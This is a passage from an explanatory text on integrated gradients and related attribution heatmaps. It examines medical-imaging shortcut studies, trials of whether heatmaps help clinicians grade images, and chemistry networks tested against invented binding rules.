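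A drop in performance does not identify the shortcut. To find candidates, the researchers made heatmaps with expected gradients, the variant of IG that averages over many baselines. The heatmaps sometimes marked the lungs, where a radiologist would look, but they also marked other regions:

| Marked region | Likely reason it differs between sources | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Letters showing the left or right side of the body | Each source uses its own style | Swapping the letters between X-rays |
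| Arrows and other annotations | Only the journal and website images contain them | Comparison with computer-altered X-rays |
| Shoulders | Patients' position in the picture | Moving the collarbones to the top edge |
| Image edges, diaphragm and outline of the heart | Patients' position and the direction of the X-ray beam | Comparison with computer-altered X-rays |

DeGrave and colleagues made the computer-altered X-rays with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. They trained the networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble those with it, and the reverse. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which matches what doctors look for. They also frequently added or removed side markers and annotations, and they changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifier reliably assigned the altered X-rays to their new class, so the alterations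 included most of the features it used.

This technique can find any difference between the two sources, whether or not the classifier relies on it, so the researchers also edited individual features by hand. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The marker typical of COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

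The opposite effects of the two markers are strong evidence that the classifier relies on them, since a reaction to clumsy editing wouldn't explain why the odds rose with one marker and fell with the other. The evidence that it relies on shoulder position is weaker. Moving the collarbones to the top edge raised the predicted odds, as the researchers expected from differences in how the patients were positioned, but this edit produces a stranger picture than a swapped letter, so the classifier may have reacted to the edit itself.

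DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a model at another hospital can also miss shortcuts, because some of them work in both places. Networks could identify a patient's sex from X-rays in both datasets. If more men than women in both had COVID-19, a model could use sex to improve its predictions at either hospital. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of disease, but they inferred this rather than measured it. Half of the performance disappeared at the new hospitals, and some of the rest may have come from shortcuts. However, different equipment can also make real signs of disease harder to recognise, which would explain part of the loss.

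Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use* reports that the team built and audited hundreds of models, because chance variation in training can produce different models from the same data. The result therefore did not depend on a single training run.

Later work found shortcuts that would be hard to see in a heatmap. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that the overall contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can serve as a shortcut for detecting COVID-19. Because these are properties of the whole image, a heatmap of a model that used them might still highlight the lungs and look reassuring.

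*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* used Grad-CAM and plain gradients instead of IG. Its heatmaps consistently marked clinically relevant regions, but the gradient maps also marked annotations, breathing tubes and the wires of heart monitors. Sicker patients are more likely to have tubes and wires, so these are less arbitrary cues than a letter in the corner, but a model that relied on them would still be of little use for detecting the disease early.

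### A repair to breast scans

Heatmaps can also reveal faults that developers introduce themselves. Singh and colleagues describe a network that used breast MRI scans to predict whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which affects the choice of treatment. Its developers examined it with IG and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. The network had learned some relevant features, but also others that came from the way the developers had processed the scans, so the developers changed both the processing and the training. Singh and colleagues give no figures for how much this improved the network.

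### Brain scans after chemotherapy

Some people report problems with memory and concentration after chemotherapy. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Classification and Visualization of Chemotherapy-Induced Cognitive Impairment in Volumetric Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for a corresponding pattern in brain scans. They scanned 55 breast cancer survivors who had received chemotherapy and 65 women with no history of breast cancer, all at rest, and calculated how strongly the signal from each point in the brain fluctuated. They then trained two networks, versions of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, to tell the groups apart.

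Both networks averaged 80% accuracy on a test set of only ten people. Random guessing would get at least eight right about 5% of the time. Lin and colleagues trained ten copies of each network on different parts of the remaining data but tested every copy on the same ten people, so the repetition adds little evidence that the result holds for other people.

The IG heatmap, averaged over the five survivors in the test set, covered the whole brain. After Lin and colleagues kept only the highest values, regions remained in all four main lobes (frontal, temporal, parietal and occipital), so the heatmap narrowed the location very little. They noted a resemblance to the default mode network, a set of regions active when a person is awake and resting, and proposed that doctors could treat the highlighted regions as trustworthy references.

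The baseline could explain the resemblance more simply. Lin and colleagues used an image of zeros, so each point's score is its average slope multiplied by its signal. Regions that are active at rest probably had a high signal, because the participants were resting. These regions could stand out in the heatmap even if the network were equally sensitive to every part of the brain. Using the comparison group's average scan as the baseline would avoid this by scoring only differences from typical activity.

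The groups also differed in more than chemotherapy. The survivors had all had cancer, and on average they were five years older and had two fewer years of education. A network could separate the groups partly by signs of age. The labels also recorded who had received chemotherapy, not who had cognitive problems, so even a perfect classifier might not have found the cause of those problems. Testing the networks on women of the same age, or on survivors with and without symptoms, would be more informative than a sharper heatmap.

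### Brain waves and cybersickness

Virtual-reality headsets make some people feel sick. In *Uncovering EEG Patterns Consistently Associated with Cybersickness Discomfort*, Yau, Center and colleagues (2025) tried to recognise this discomfort from electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Participants listened to beeps while wearing a headset, and three networks (EEGNet, EEG Conformer and a vision transformer) classified the 0.8 seconds of EEG recorded after each beep. The two datasets had 29 and 36 participants and used different headsets and virtual scenes.

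To find out which electrodes mattered, Yau and colleagues added up each electrode's IG scores over time and averaged the totals over many training runs. In the first dataset, an electrode on the left front of the head consistently had the highest score for discomfort. The researchers varied the network, the random starting point and the data preparation, and the same few electrodes still scored highest. They conclude that the left frontal, central and right parietal areas are useful for detecting discomfort.

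Stable scores are reassuring only if the networks had learned to recognise discomfort. The researchers first tested each network on people it had never seen, then adjusted it to each person using some of that person's own recordings. In the second dataset, average accuracy rose from 48–52%, about the same as guessing, to 74–92% after the adjustment.

However, each person in the second dataset had a single label of high or low discomfort for the whole session. A network adjusted to such a person can succeed by always giving the same answer, without detecting discomfort. People in the first dataset who felt discomfort only part of the time provide a better test. For them, the best average accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

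Yau and colleagues based their heatmaps on people for whom accuracy exceeded 75%. This sensibly avoided explaining failed predictions, but it left only five or six people per network in the first dataset. They also examined the few people whose labels changed and whom a network classified well, and found high scores at several of the same electrodes. These cases are the most relevant evidence in the study, since the network had to distinguish two states of the same person. They are also the most likely to reflect luck, because the researchers picked them from many people and runs.

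The two datasets agree less closely than the general description suggests. Left frontal electrodes indicated discomfort in the first dataset but low discomfort in the second. The researchers point out that these two groups gave similar ratings, about 1.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, because the second experiment made people feel worse overall. This explanation is reasonable, but they must have arrived at it after seeing the results. They also named several important electrodes for each group, so some were likely to fall in similar areas by chance. Yau and colleagues call their findings candidates for future testing and warn against inferring which parts of the brain produced the signals.

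### Why has a patient's risk gone up?

Hospital software can recalculate a patient's risk whenever the record changes. For a doctor who receives an alert, comparing the patient with their own record from a day earlier is often more useful than comparing them with an average or healthy person. IG can make that comparison by using the earlier record as its baseline. Because IG satisfies completeness, the attributions then add up to the rise in predicted risk between the two records.

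A small invented model shows how much this choice matters. Let f be a patient's fever in degrees above normal, let d be 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and let the predicted risk be 0.05 × f × (1 + d). A patient with diabetes had no fever yesterday and has a fever of 3 degrees today, so the predicted risk has risen from 0 to 0.30.

| Baseline | Fever | Diabetes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
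| The same patient yesterday | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| A patient with neither condition | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.30 |

With yesterday's record as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes the alert entirely to the fever, because nothing else has changed. This correctly explains the alert but doesn't show that diabetes doubles the effect of the fever. A doctor who saw only these scores might underestimate how much the patient's medical history matters. The second baseline gives the diabetes a score too, but its scores mix today's changes with long-standing conditions.

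Real records also have gaps. If nobody ordered a blood test yesterday, the earlier record has no value for it, and the developer has to supply one. If the developer fills in a normal value, an abnormal result today counts as a sudden change, even if the patient has had the same result for months.

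## Do doctors grade better when they are shown the heatmap?

Developers often show doctors heatmaps of what influenced a prediction to help them judge when to trust it. In the most direct test of IG heatmaps for this purpose, ophthalmologists graded retinal photographs more accurately when they saw a network's predicted grades. Adding a heatmap made little further difference for most photographs and may have caused mistakes on healthy eyes.

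### Ten ophthalmologists and a grading network

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes. Five were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists and one was a retina fellow, a doctor still training in that specialty. They used the five grades of diabetic retinopathy described above, from none to proliferative, and worked in three conditions:

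- Unassisted: the doctor saw only the photograph.
- Grades only: the doctor also saw a bar chart of the network's score for each grade.
- Grades plus heatmap: the doctor saw the bar chart and an IG heatmap.

The researchers compared the doctors' answers with grades that a panel of specialists had agreed on. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cases of moderate or worse disease that the doctors recognised as such. Specificity is the share of the remaining cases that they correctly graded below moderate. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

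| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) |
| Grades only | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) |
| Grades plus heatmap | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

Most of the improvement between the first and last rows came from the model's grades, not the heatmap. Showing doctors the grades raised sensitivity by 8.1 points, and adding the heatmap raised it by another 1.2. The confidence intervals for grades alone and for grades with the heatmap overlap almost completely, so the second gain could easily be chance.

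Sayres and colleagues say that sensitivity rose without a corresponding drop in specificity. Specificity did fall slightly, which matters in screening because most people screened are healthy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have moderate or worse disease. At the rates in the table, doctors shown the model's grades would find about 8 more of these patients and raise 4 or 5 more false alarms. If they were also shown the heatmap, they would find about 1 more patient and raise another 5 false alarms.

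The researchers also measured how often the doctors chose exactly the right grade. Seeing the model's grades alone improved accuracy overall (P < 0.001). Seeing the grades plus the heatmap improved accuracy for patients with retinopathy (P < 0.001) but reduced it for patients without retinopathy (P = 0.006). These comparisons appear to be with unassisted grading, so the improvement for patients with retinopathy again includes the effect of the grades. The heatmap is the likelier cause of the extra mistakes on patients without retinopathy, since grades alone improved accuracy overall. Comparing the two assisted conditions on only these patients would show whether it is.

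The specificity figures in the table can leave out some of these mistakes. Grading a healthy eye as mild is wrong, but it doesn't lower specificity, because mild disease is still below the moderate threshold.

Sayres and colleagues found that, for most cases, showing doctors the heatmap along with the network's grades was no more effective than showing the grades alone. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier abstract on the project, lists some exceptions. It covers nine readers and 1,804 images, so its figures differ from the published ones. Heatmaps helped when a patient had some retinopathy but the network was uncertain, when the photograph was poor, and when proliferative disease had signs that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. These are plausible uses, since a doctor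 can overlook a faint scar but recognise it once a heatmap draws attention to it. The abstract does not give the size of the benefit.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), Google's public account of the study, credits explanations with making doctors more accurate, but both of its examples come from the grades-only condition, in which doctors saw a bar chart of the network's predictions and no heatmap. In one example, two of three unassisted doctors saw no disease in an eye with moderate retinopathy. All three doctors who saw the bar chart graded the eye correctly, even though moderate was not the network's top choice. The chart showed that the network was unsure, which may have been enough to make them look again.

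### Confidence and time

Both kinds of assistance made doctors more confident and slower. Confidence alone is a poor reason to show a heatmap, because doctors can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Nale (2018), reporting on a conference talk about the nine-reader version, puts the extra time at 10 to 30 seconds per image, which would add 5 to 15 hours over 1,800 images.

Some of the delay probably came from unfamiliarity. Grading became faster in all three conditions as the experiment went on, and it sped up most with heatmaps.

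Retina specialists who had assistance were more accurate than unassisted specialists or the network alone. They can't have just been copying the network, since that would only have matched its accuracy. This supports assisted grading, but it doesn't show that the specialists needed the heatmap.

### Why might a heatmap mislead on a healthy eye?

IG divides its total among the pixels even when the eye has no lesion, which could mislead a doctor. Suppose, for example, that the output is the predicted probability of disease, and that it is 0 for the baseline.

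| | Diseased eye | Healthy eye |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring region | Haemorrhage, 0.70 | Crossing of two vessels, 0.05 |
| Next region | Exudate, 0.25 | Optic disc, 0.03 |
| Everything else | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Total, equal to the predicted probability | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Both columns satisfy completeness, and the network is right about both eyes. But if the software scales each heatmap so that its highest score appears at full brightness, the harmless vessel crossing looks as bright as the haemorrhage, even though the haemorrhage's score is 14 times as high. A doctor who takes brightness as a sign of disease may then mistake the crossing for a lesion.

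Using the same brightness scale for every patient would make this healthy eye's heatmap almost dark. This scale would not always help, because completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so large positive and negative scores can cancel out and still leave bright pixels. The heatmap can also mislead if the software computes it for the network's top grade. For a healthy eye, that grade is "none", so bright pixels mark evidence that the eye is healthy, and a doctor could easily mistake them for signs of disease.

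These are possible explanations of the 2019 result, and testing them would require showing doctors the same healthy eyes with different displays. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) offers a little support from breast MRI. For a scan with a malignant tumour, most attribution methods highlighted the lesion. For a scan without a lesion, their heatmaps varied more, which the study attributes to having no specific place to highlight. But the model was only 57% accurate, and the study compared the heatmaps by eye.

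### Circles in a Spanish screening programme

One remedy is to show marks only when the network reports disease. The University Hospital of Navarre in Spain does this in NaIA-RD, a screening system it has used since July 2020. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2019 study as the reason for this rule, although none of that study's three conditions tested it.

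Four general practitioners (GPs) examine the photographs and decide which patients to refer to an ophthalmologist. NaIA-RD recommends for or against referral. If it recommends referral because of retinopathy, it also marks the photograph:

1. It computes IG scores for the pixels with 20 steps, using a ResNet34 image classifier.
2. It groups nearby pixels from the resulting map into clusters.
3. It draws a circle around each cluster.

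The circles are easier to read than scattered coloured pixels, but they no longer show which marks had the highest scores. Pinto and colleagues say the circles usually highlight signs such as haemorrhages, but give no count.

The rule removes marks from most healthy eyes but not from those that the network wrongly classifies as diseased, where a misleading mark could do the most harm. In a test on eyes that ophthalmologists had graded, the system flagged about 5% of those without referable retinopathy, and it would have circled something in each of them. Under the rule, a doctor also gets no marks when the network misses a lesion.

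Pinto and colleagues compared 19,828 patients screened before the system was introduced with 22,962 screened afterwards. Between 2018–2019 and 2022–2023, the share of patients who needed an eye examination in person rose from 3.08% to 4.65%, while the GPs referred 13.3% fewer patients. The GPs therefore seemed to be choosing the right patients more often. Their agreement with the system also rose, from 0.20 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

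This design can't isolate the effect of the circles. GPs received them together with the referral recommendations, contrast-enhanced photographs and a worklist they could sort by risk, any of which could have improved their choices. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that, without a control group, they can't conclusively attribute the improvement even to the system as a whole.

The choice of years also favours the system. The examination rate fell from 2015 to its lowest point just before the system arrived, and the later rates were similar to those in the programme's early years. The pandemic also brought an unusual number of unreadable photographs in 2020 and 2021.

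One GP accepted 87% of the system's referral recommendations, and another accepted only 23%. An ophthalmologist reviewed 328 of the rejected recommendations without knowing what the system had proposed, and agreed with the system's recommendation in 93% of cases. The circles evidently did not persuade every GP, though the system also recommends referral for unreadable photographs, which may have no circles. The hospital could measure the circles' effect by hiding them for a random half of the patients and changing nothing else.

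### Do later studies agree?

Most later studies that separate the heatmap's effect from the prediction's also find little or no gain in accuracy. The broadest collection is the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). It covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, including six that used IG. The review does not include the 2019 retina study, so its evidence is independent of that study.

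One of the strongest studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues is by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), who asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that surgeons made after seeing it were wrong. Ud Din and colleagues count the full rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result for explanations. Their finding that 23 of 34 studies showed better decisions therefore includes gains that came mainly from the prediction.

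Other studies in the review had similar or worse results. Adding coloured heatmaps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists. Ten radiologists looking for prostate lesions on MRI did no better with attribution heatmaps, including IG. Among 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. Studies in this field have a median of ten clinicians, so many could miss a modest benefit.

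A heatmap might still be worth showing if it helped doctors catch the model's errors. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, tested this with 31 medical geneticists, who tried to recognise genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces. Each geneticist made a diagnosis, saw the model's output and then could change the diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 18 geneticists to see only the model's predictions and 13 to also see heatmaps made with DeepLIFT, a method related to IG.

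| | Predictions only | Predictions plus heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Change in correct diagnoses, all photographs | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |
| When the model was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| When the model was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Change in confidence when the model was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The heatmaps did not significantly improve accuracy. When the model was wrong, the geneticists who saw heatmaps rightly lost more confidence than those who didn't, but the wrong predictions lowered both groups' accuracy by about the same amount. With only 13 people in the heatmap group, the study could have missed a small difference.

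Better heatmaps might not solve this problem. Ud Din and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not make them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed the heatmaps by hand, so errors in an attribution method can't explain the result.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, published in 2025, reports the clearest exception. It compared predictions alone with predictions plus explanations for 76 dermatologists. Average accuracy, with equal weight for sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The researchers had designed the explanations to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning, so the result may not apply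 to a map of pixel scores. The prostate studies in the review support this caution. Radiologists rated attribution heatmaps poorly but responded well to explanations based on medical concepts, although different people took part in each study.

An unconvincing heatmap may also lead doctors to reject a correct prediction. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), a model correctly identified one lesion as malignant, but seven of eight readers thought its heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of benign. The heatmap may have made them distrust the prediction, or they may have faulted the heatmap because they already disagreed with the prediction. Showing the same prediction to other readers without the heatmap would help distinguish these explanations.

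## Do models of molecules learn the right chemistry?

Researchers can know which atoms in a molecule should matter to a network if they invent a rule, label thousands of molecules by it and train the network on the labels. They have no such check for retinal photographs, because nobody knows exactly which pixels should decide the grade. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) found that IG could give high scores to the wrong atoms even when a network's predictions were nearly perfect. They concluded that such networks had learned the wrong rules, and they were able to make several of them fail. But *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that IG can also credit the wrong atoms when a network follows the rule exactly.

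### A molecule as a graph

Drug developers use these networks for virtual screening, which is predicting which molecules will bind to a target, such as a protein, before testing them in a laboratory. A model can do well at this without learning how binding works. For example, *PlayMolecule Glimpse* mentions that heavier molecules tend to bind more strongly, so a network could predict binding strength from weight alone.

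The 2017 paper applied IG to a graph convolutional network for virtual screening. The network receives two kinds of features:

- For each atom, a list of numbers with a 1 for its element and a 0 for every other element.
- For each pair of atoms, a similar list that gives either the type of bond between them or their distance apart in the molecule.

The network then repeatedly combines these features, so that an atom's numbers come to reflect its surroundings as well.

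Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline with all features set to 0, which represents atoms with no element and no bonds. Halfway from this baseline to the molecule, a carbon atom has 0.5 in the place for carbon, which describes no real atom. A molecule without nitrogen has a 0 in every place for nitrogen, as does the baseline, so IG can't assign a score to the absence of nitrogen.

In one active molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the predicted score and all other pairs contributed −3%. That leaves about 57% for the individual atoms. This split is hard to check because there is no measured split to compare it with.

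IG was more useful on a related network called W1N2, where it gave several atoms in the same molecule identical scores despite their different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues examined the design and found that the network did not fully combine the features of atoms and pairs. As a result, all atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type contributed equally. In methoxyethane (CH₃–O–CH₂–CH₃), for example, such a network could not distinguish the two end carbons, although the left one is next to an oxygen and the right one is next to another carbon.

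The researchers could make this diagnosis without relying on anyone's opinion about which atoms matter, because identical scores for atoms in different surroundings were suspicious whatever the target. They could also confirm the cause in the network's design. They did not report whether fixing it improved the predictions.

### Sixteen invented rules

In a 2019 PNAS study, McCloskey and colleagues built 16 rules from ten functional groups, small arrangements of atoms that chemists treat as units. Each rule combined up to four groups using "and", "or" and "no". One rule required a primary amine (a nitrogen with two hydrogens), an ether (an oxygen between two carbons) and a phenyl group (a ring of six carbons). For each rule, they labelled a molecule as binding to an imaginary protein if it obeyed the rule.

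The researchers took real molecules from ZINC12, a public database, and balanced the data to discourage shortcuts. Three groups can be present or absent in eight combinations, and each combination had 1,200 molecules, with about a tenth reserved for testing. For each rule, they trained a graph convolutional network and a message-passing network, two designs in which information passes between neighbouring atoms.

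McCloskey and colleagues used a blank molecule as the baseline and wanted the networks to predict a binding probability of 0.5 for it. Each batch of 99 training examples therefore contained 33 real molecules, 33 blank ones labelled as binding and 33 blank ones labelled as not binding, which made 0.5 the best prediction for a blank molecule. By completeness, a molecule's IG scores then add up to about 0.5 when the network predicts a binding probability near 1, and to about −0.5 when it predicts one near 0. They computed IG with 90 steps and divided the score of each atom pair equally between its two atoms.

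### Attribution-AUC

McCloskey and colleagues introduced the attribution-AUC to compare the scores with the rule. It is the probability that a randomly chosen atom from the required groups scores higher than a randomly chosen atom from the rest of the molecule. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

Suppose a molecule has six atoms, three of which belong to the required group:

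| Atom | In the required group? | IG score | Atoms outside the group that it outranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.40 | 3 |
| B | No | 0.25 | |
| C | Yes | 0.15 | 2 |
| D | No | 0.12 | |
| E | Yes | 0.05 | 1 |
| F | No | 0.03 | |

There are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to pair an atom in the group with one outside it. The atom in the group has the higher score in 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 of them, so the attribution-AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. Only the order of the scores matters, so the result would be the same if atom A had a score of 40 instead of 0.40.

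If a group must be absent, its atoms should count against binding, so the researchers reverse the signs of all the scores before ranking them. If a rule requires some groups to be present and others to be absent, they average the two results. When more than one set of atoms could satisfy the rule, they use the set that gives the highest result.

The table shows some of the rules. The prediction columns give the ordinary AUC, the probability that the network ranks a binding molecule above a non-binding one.

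| Rule | Graph convolution, prediction | Graph convolution, attribution | Message passing, prediction | Message passing, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| No primary amine | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Fluoride and alcohol and no alkene | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
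| Fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Both networks predicted almost perfectly, but attribution-AUC tended to fall as the rules became more complex. For the rule with an amine, an ether and a phenyl group, an atom outside the groups ranked above one inside them in about 30% of comparisons.

The balanced data may explain part of this decline. For that rule, seven of the eight combinations lack at least one required group. The network should classify these molecules as non-binding because a group is missing, but IG can only distribute the negative total among the atoms that are present. The amine in such a molecule may therefore not rank above the other atoms, even if the network has learned the rule. Reporting the attribution-AUC separately for binding molecules would show how much this matters.

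### Was the network wrong, or the attribution?

McCloskey and colleagues recognised that a low attribution-AUC could mean that either the network or IG was at fault. To find out which, they looked for atoms with unexpected scores, altered the molecule around those atoms and checked whether the network now misclassified it. Mudrakarta and colleagues had used a similar approach to attack question-answering models.

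For the rule with an amine, an ether and a phenyl group, the graph convolutional network gave one binding molecule a score of 0.97. Some atoms in its rings had high IG scores although they belonged to none of the three groups. The researchers altered these atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still obeyed the rule, but the network gave it a score of only 0.20.

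In the second example, which was for the last rule in the table, a carbonyl carbon (one with a double bond to oxygen) had a misplaced score. When the researchers changed the double bond to a single bond, the network's output fell from 0.97 to 0.018, although they report that the molecule still satisfied the rule.

Both networks clearly failed to follow their rules, but the second example may not confirm the attribution. Changing a carbonyl's double bond to a single bond normally creates an alcohol, which this rule allows only if the molecule also has a primary amine. The network may have learned to reject alcohols without learning the exception, which would be a different fault from the one that the score on the original carbonyl seemed to show.

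The researchers found at least one successful attack for every rule without a high attribution-AUC, but they don't report looking for attacks on the rules with a high one. If the networks for those rules were just as easy to fool, attribution-AUC would not distinguish good networks from bad ones. The researchers also did not compare their edits with similar edits to low-scoring atoms, which would have served as a control, like the control prefixes in the question-answering study.

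McCloskey and colleagues say they assume that IG is faithful, then cite the successful attacks as confirmation. The attacks do support IG, particularly if the researchers tried few edits before one worked, but the researchers didn't report how many they tried. The near-perfect attribution-AUCs for simple rules are also encouraging, since IG would be unlikely to find the right groups so consistently by chance.

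The next experiment used real molecules related to the protein ADRB2, taken from the virtual screening dataset DUD-E, but the labels were again invented. A molecule was positive only if it contained both a benzene ring and a chain of two carbons attached to a charged nitrogen. A graph convolutional network reached a prediction AUC of 1.0 on held-out molecules, but its attribution-AUC was only 0.11.

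The high attributions consistently marked only the charged nitrogen. This fits the figure of 0.11, since the pattern has nine atoms and a molecule's result would be 1/9 if the nitrogen outranked every atom outside the pattern and the other eight ranked below all of them. When the researchers altered a positive molecule so that it no longer fitted the pattern, the network's score for it fell only from 0.999 to 0.995. Here the attributions correctly suggested that the network was ignoring most of the rule.

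McCloskey and colleagues recommend this procedure to chemists who have a hypothesis about how real molecules bind. If a network can't learn the hypothesis properly from invented labels on the same molecules, the data probably contain shortcuts that a network trained on real measurements could also rely on. The procedure tests the data and the network, but it can't show whether the hypothesis is true.

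### Similar faults without IG

In *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, Sundar and Colwell (2020) used a different attribution method and found the same problem. They studied simpler models whose input is a molecule's fingerprint, a list of 2,048 zeros and ones that record which small fragments the molecule contains. Some of these models, such as random forests, have no gradients, so IG doesn't apply. Sundar and Colwell instead looked for a subset of the fingerprint that was enough to keep the model's score almost unchanged.

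Sundar and Colwell used four invented rules, each requiring three fragments for a molecule to be active, with 600 active and 600 inactive molecules per rule. Many of the models predicted very well but relied on the wrong fragments. Logistic regression tended to miss relevant atoms, while random forests tended to include irrelevant ones. They used these errors to design molecules that fooled the models.

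One rule required benzene, an alkyne and a hydroxyl group, yet benzene was not among the 20 features most strongly correlated with activity. The researchers added inactive molecules that contained some but not all of the required fragments, which made benzene more informative. The models then missed fewer relevant atoms, but they still treated some irrelevant atoms as relevant and could still be fooled. They often made this mistake with ethers, because ethers often occur alongside benzene and alkynes in ZINC12.

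These results make McCloskey and colleagues' conclusion more credible because they show that models can learn wrong rules from this kind of data, whether or not anyone uses IG. But they don't show that IG identified the right fault in each of the earlier networks. *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features* applies IG to the hidden neurons of networks that use fingerprints, then scores atoms by the substructures associated with the important neurons.

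*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) adapted common attribution methods to graph networks and compared them on tasks where a program can compute which atoms determine the answer. Two of the tasks combine a carbonyl with a fluoride or an alkane. McCloskey and colleagues had used the same combinations and found attribution-AUCs between 0.61 and 0.83, which they blamed on the networks. If they were right, a faithful attribution method would score lower in such a comparison because it shows which atoms the network uses. Matuszek and colleagues make the same general objection to benchmarks with trained networks, because nothing guarantees that these networks use the intended atoms.

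### Networks with known rules

Matuszek and colleagues set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand, instead of training them, so that each network detects one particular group of atoms. They tested each network on molecules with the group and on more than 5 million without it, and found no errors. If an attribution marks the wrong atoms for one of these networks, the attribution method is therefore at fault.

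Each network had two versions that differed only in the last step, which combined the signals from the atoms into one output. The first version took the largest signal, while the second used a formula that capped the output at 1 and let more than one copy of the group contribute to the gradient. Both classified every molecule correctly. But IG ranked all the right atoms above all the others in every positive molecule for only 1 of the 14 groups with the first version, compared with 11 with the second. No other method came close to this, although the researchers tested some of the slower ones on far fewer molecules.

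The failures come from the path. A small example shows how an irrelevant atom can receive credit. Let a be 1 if a required atom is present and b be 1 if an unrelated atom is present, and compare two networks:

- Network 1: output = a
- Network 2: output = a × (1 + b), capped at 1

For a real molecule, a and b are each 0 or 1, and both networks return a, so the unrelated atom b never changes the output. But IG also evaluates the networks at points where both atoms are partly present. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the second network's output reaches its cap when a and b are about 0.62. Before that, increasing b raises the output, so IG gives the required atom a 0.81 and the unrelated atom 0.19, compared with 1 and 0 in the first network.

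This doesn't violate implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input. These two give the same outputs for all real molecules but different outputs for the partial atoms along the path.

Matuszek and colleagues traced the same kind of error in one of their networks, which was built to detect a group containing nitrogen. IG ranked a carbon in a ring above that nitrogen. The carbon didn't affect the final prediction, but it increased the network's internal signals near the point where the output switched on. IG failed on only two molecules for this group, but for another group it ranked the atoms imperfectly in about 15% of molecules. The researchers also built a second network for a group on which IG had been perfect. This network made the same predictions as the first but passed redundant messages between neighbouring atoms, and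 its IG scores spread across the molecule.

Matuszek and colleagues stress that hand-built networks can't show how often this happens in trained ones, and their 14 groups exclude rings such as phenyl. The 15% is also not comparable with the 2018 attribution-AUC of 0.70, because the benchmark counts a single misplaced atom as a failure. But the benchmark shows that a low attribution-AUC doesn't prove that a network learned the wrong chemistry, so testing the network on altered molecules is still necessary.

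### Predicting chemical reactions

*Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction* (Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee, 2021) studied the Molecular Transformer, which was then the leading model for predicting the products of chemical reactions. The model was trained on real reactions from US patents. It receives the starting materials as text, in a notation called SMILES, and writes the most likely product in the same notation.

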